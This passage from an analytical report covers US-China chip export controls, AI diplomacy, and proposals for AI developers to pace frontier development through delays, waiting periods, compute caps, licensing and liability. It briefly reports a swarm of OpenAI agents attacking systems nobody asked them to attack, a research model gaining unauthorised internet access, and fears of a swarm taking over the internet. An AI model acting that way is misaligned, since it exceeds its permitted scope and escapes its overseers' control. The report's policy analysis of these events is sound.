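| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of American chips in other countries | Reduced |

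After the December 2025 decision, the US government approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. A House committee published the licence records on 19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that the approvals run to May 2026 and are marked "Approved, not shipped", so the records do not show how many chips arrived.

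Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. Sellers also need additional licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

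The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China, and said he understood both sides. So the administration was weighing its lead in AI against trade and diplomacy.

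Congress may soon leave the president less room for such choices. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

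According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argues that restrictions on chip sales to China could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market for its own chips. The same article reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Both could be right, because a ban might slow China for a few years and make it more self-sufficient afterwards. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

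Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s as China tries to develop its own chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). If he is right, Huawei is gaining a partly protected market even while the United States allows some H200 sales. That weakens Huang's case for selling the chips, but it also suggests that banning them would change less than either side expects.

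### How far behind China is in computing

Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in developing its own chips, according to AsiaOne. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work, though China has plenty of electricity. Suppose China's largest AI data centre had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. A training run that took three months using the whole American site would then take about three and a half years at the Chinese site.

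However, two buildings are a poor measure of the gap between two countries. A developer can spread work over several sites or rent chips abroad, and the Chinese government may have facilities that outsiders do not know about. Still, closing the gap by construction alone would take a long time. If the Chinese site in the example doubled its capacity every year, it would need almost four years to match the American site's present capacity, and by then the American site would probably no longer be the largest.

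The best open-weight Chinese models are only months behind the leading public American ones, even though China has far less computing power. Copying may explain much of why the gap in models is so small. A shortage of chips could matter more as companies use AI agents for research, because running millions of agents requires many chips.

### Responses to the calls for a slowdown

When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Trump refused, saying that China would catch up. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He also expressed the idea of a decisive advantage, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

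The Chinese government also criticized the calls, describing them as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. But Amodei's essay had also said that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, so China's reaction is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer for both countries to slow down equally. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) notes that China was promoting cooperation at the same time.

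Chinese officials had already acknowledged similar dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists loss of human control over AI as a possible future risk. The committee released a second version in September 2025. The framework is some evidence that China's leadership has considered the risk, though it does not commit China to slowing down.

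### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments kept talking despite these exchanges. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises.

Bessent described the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The arrangement includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed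 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 19 November Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding will work.

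These agreements cover accidents and the use of weapons, so both sides can carry them out without slowing AI development. A phone line also avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it reveals no secrets. But to check that a human approves every major attack, an inspector might have to examine the other side's command systems, which neither military is likely to allow.

Comparing test methods could still help with a later agreement on speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that thinks the hazard is low will not slow down, whatever its rival does. Governments that test models the same way have a better chance of agreeing on how dangerous those models are. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

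### Whether they are in the same race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. They said governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They also cited a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public statements or known investments that it was racing to AGI. Their argument is now weaker for the United States, whose president says openly that he wants to win.

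China's official goals put more weight on using AI widely. Its government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The American plan also promotes adoption, but presents being first as a matter of national security.

Public funding in the two countries looks more alike, because both governments subsidise chip factories and leave most spending on frontier models to companies. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. In 2024 China set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Each government wants a secure supply of chips whether or not it believes AGI is near.

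The chip trade is better evidence of each government's beliefs than its slogans. The United States would hardly have licensed almost 900,000 AI chips for China, its main rival, if it were convinced that the first AGI would dominate the world. China would probably have bought every chip it could get if it put building AGI ahead of everything else, though it may have held back for fear that the United States would cut off supplies again. Even so, both governments have behaved as if they expect a long economic and military rivalry in which trade and self-sufficiency also matter.

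In a long rivalry, being first may matter less than *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through the economy. Suppose one country's AI makes the firms that use it 30% more productive, but only a fifth of the economy uses it. Another country's AI adds only 20%, but three-fifths of its economy uses it. The first country gains 6% overall and the second 12%. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States gained more by spreading new manufacturing methods across many industries.

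Diffusion matters most if AI improves steadily and followers can copy it. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a few months' lead at the frontier could matter more than years of wider adoption. A government that isn't sure which to expect has reason to pursue both adoption and a frontier lead. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, such as METR's findings at Anthropic, could therefore lead China to start racing for the frontier, which many Americans think it is already doing.

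## Attempts by AI developers to slow down together

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI development. In 2026, calls for a slowdown came largely from inside AI companies, first from employees and then from chief executives.

### The statement and the two essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need more time once AI automates AI research, but that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

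John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that people at rival companies are worried, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too. This could matter a great deal if each company would slow down provided it trusted the others to do the same. But signatories give up little by signing, and most cannot commit their employers to anything.

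On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

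He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
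- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The same day, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, describes Hassabis's support as more cautious than Altman's or Musk's.

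On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that set no speed limit. It calls for four levels of checks on their work, with roles for outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start".

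In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

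### What the companies did

Alongside the second essay, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the *pretraining* of its next models, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following.

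OpenAI had earlier paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a different reason. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack eight days later, so this pause was probably also a response to an incident.

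OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that companies can hold back together, because they followed incidents. A company has reason to repair a fault that could ruin it whatever its rivals are doing, and it can start again once the fault is fixed. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and he presents it as a first step towards following the proposed law voluntarily. But Anthropic acted alone, and nothing obliges its rivals to match it.

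Anthropic used to doubt that a pause by one company would achieve much. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic's earlier view that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that was missing. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improving AI for a leap in its Gemini models.

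### How much time the measures gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has postponed a training run but has not stopped its research. Its staff and AI agents can spend the six weeks finding better methods for the run that starts in January.

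A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model. The table shows Lifland's median estimates of how much later AI would reach two milestones.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as progress accelerates | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every improvement | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

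If a developer waited two weeks before using each of four successive models for research, the delays would total eight weeks. The developer would lose less than eight weeks of progress, because the older models could keep working in the meantime.

All these figures come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and thinks it would take many years to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. But the basic reasoning about the six-week delay does not depend on the model's details.

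Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can use up much of Anthropic's lead while giving the world only a few more days. Such a delay is an inefficient way to gain time, but it may work better as a signal, because rivals have more reason to believe a company that has given something up.

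A leader that delays may instead encourage its closest rival to speed up. In Harris and Vickers's model of a patent race, both firms work harder as the gap between them narrows.

### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals that weaken competition, and a pact to improve products more slowly is an obvious target for a lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They also cite the July statement, in which employees acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone.

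Executives who publicly support a rival's essay could each have reached the same opinion independently, so their support is not clearly an agreement. A private meeting to settle release dates would be much riskier legally, so even a weak lawsuit may discourage the detailed discussions that a joint slowdown would need.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

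Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. One contributor warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

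Another paper cited a 1978 US Supreme Court decision. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The court rejected that defence. AI companies therefore cannot count on a judge accepting safety as a justification for an agreement to compete less.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact, but not to a law like the one Amodei proposes. Companies do not need an agreement if the government makes the rule. Auctions on a stock exchange avoid the need for a pact in the same way. The subscribers say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or to any one company slowing down by itself. Altman also said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety assurances.

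### Checking what rivals are doing

A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have also slowed down, including on unreleased models. Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. A rule could then require companies to shift computing power away from capabilities research. The table shows their illustration of this, with rounded figures that do not describe any real company.

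| Use of computing power | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Running safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen (2026) write on the proposal's website that each company would keep a database of every job its chips run, recording the user, the model, the type of chip and the hours it took. The company would then classify each job as capabilities work or something else.

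Dean and Larsen accept that these records alone would not be reliable enough, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company limited to 15% could secretly use 21%, two-fifths more than allowed.

The classification is also debatable, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and easier to sell. A competitor could learn from a job log which ideas a company is testing, so companies would have to trust the auditor to publish only the totals, just as states have to trust weapons inspectors not to reveal military secrets.

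Evaluators inside the company could examine unreleased models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who works at a company's invitation has no such backing. The company can also redact the most informative evidence before the public sees it, as METR found at Anthropic.

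The law Amodei proposed in November would partly meet this objection, because it would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and let the government block dangerous projects. Until Congress passes such a law, the evaluators can find out that a company has broken its promise but cannot make it stop.

### Countries outside the agreement

An American law would cover every company working in the United States, but it would not bind China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States still has enough of a lead to slow down, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

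If China used two-thirds of its computing power for capabilities research and American companies used only 15% of theirs, the American companies together would still use about twice as much for that research as China. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its resources when American companies could not. If the American total were split equally between five companies, each would have only about 40% as much for capabilities research as a single Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work.

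A slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The earlier example of a follower that only copies gives a rough idea of the effect. If the leader's growth falls from 100% a year to 50%, the follower's eventually falls to 50% as well, but the leader's technology ends up at twice the follower's level instead of three times. If China's own research matters more than copying, the lead shrinks faster.

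These replies make a slowdown of a few months look feasible, but they do not support one lasting many years, which Lifland thinks safety requires. He therefore favours an early pause followed by a determined attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei puts more weight on keeping ahead of authoritarian states. Much of this disagreement stems from uncertainty about how long it would take to learn to control superintelligent AI, on which nobody has good evidence.

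### Whether the leaders want protection

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could gain from rules that preserve the current ranking. The Trump administration made a similar accusation when it described the request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

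Some of what Amodei has done is hard to explain in this way. A leader that delays its own training gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. But these are only proposals, and Anthropic loses nothing by them unless Congress acts.

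The companies' motives matter less than the effects of particular rules. An expensive licence favours companies that can already afford it. A limit on the share of computing power used for research favours whoever owns the most chips, but would let smaller developers catch up if it applied only to the largest. An antitrust exemption is the riskiest, since it would let the leading companies decide matters among themselves. A company can also want a slower pace for selfish reasons and still be right about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms slow down only out of self-interest.

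### How each instrument changes incentives

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. The proposed mechanisms affect companies very differently.

A voluntary delay does not change the rewards for racing. It can change what rivals do only if they were waiting for someone else to go first, or if customers and employees reward the company for its caution. Amodei relies partly on the second effect. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that a company that races to build superintelligence to set a good example also encourages others to race.

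Under a *conditional commitment*, a company promises to slow down only if enough others do, which removes the risk of slowing down alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two firms get 3 each if both hold their pace and 2 each if both speed up. A firm that signs a binding promise to hold its pace as long as the other does too gets 3 if the other signs and still gets 2 if the other doesn't, so it never loses by signing.

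The agreement has to be binding because a firm that secretly speeds up while the other holds back gets 4. If the payoffs are amounts of money and an auditor catches cheating half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2 to make cheating unprofitable. The promises in Anthropic's February policy depend on what its competitors do, but there is no penalty for breaking them, and Anthropic can rewrite them.

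The companies would also have to decide how many must join for a pact to take effect. In the earlier example, where five rivals are each 90% likely to be willing, a pact that requires all five has a 59% chance of taking effect, while one that requires at least four has a 92% chance. The second pact may leave one company free to race, and if it pulled ahead, the other four might not keep their promises for long.

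Under *licensing*, a company needs the government's permission to train or release a model. Finishing first is worth little until the government approves the model, so the company has a reason to spend more on safety. This works only if the government can recognise a safe model. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but expects its decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature.

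*Liability* requires a company to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. It gives a company a reason to be careful even without an agreement and even when its rivals are careless. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $200 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 billion a year. Amodei wants liability in addition to regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own.

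*Limits on computing* don't require anyone to judge how dangerous each model is. They also cost companies less than they first appear to, because chips taken away from research can serve paying customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the computing power that serves customers more than doubles. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. But a cap treats careful and reckless companies alike, so neither gains by becoming safer.

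Amodei would rather block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Such rules reward safety work, but they require the difficult judgements that a cap avoids.

In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare limits on computing power for AI research and development with waiting periods before deployment. They find the two about equally good, slightly prefer the limits, and would ideally combine them. A limit slows research as soon as it takes effect, while they expect a waiting period to bring more of its benefit in the long run. They consider the two options so close in value that political feasibility should decide between them.

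### Signs that a slowdown is working

The most direct evidence that AI developers had slowed down together would be that the best internal models at several companies were improving more slowly at the same time. Public releases are a poor guide because a company can hold back a product while continuing to improve the model behind it.

Small changes would be hard to detect. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up was wide enough to include a slowdown from 1.9 times the earlier pace to 1.6 times. A delay of two or three days would go unnoticed. Audited figures on computing power could reveal a change within weeks, but a company that uses less computing power for research may still progress quickly if its methods improve.

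Progress might slow because chips are scarce or the remaining problems are harder, even if a rule has no effect. A slowdown would be stronger evidence that the rule worked if it began when the rule took effect and appeared only at the companies the rule covered.

Even a real slowdown helps only if safety work catches up. Evaluators could track whether models of a given capability cause fewer serious incidents than earlier ones did, and whether companies can protect their model weights from better-equipped thieves. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If it published its criteria beforehand and let its evaluators apply them, outsiders could judge whether it had kept its word. They would have stronger evidence if a rival released a better model during the delay and Anthropic kept waiting.
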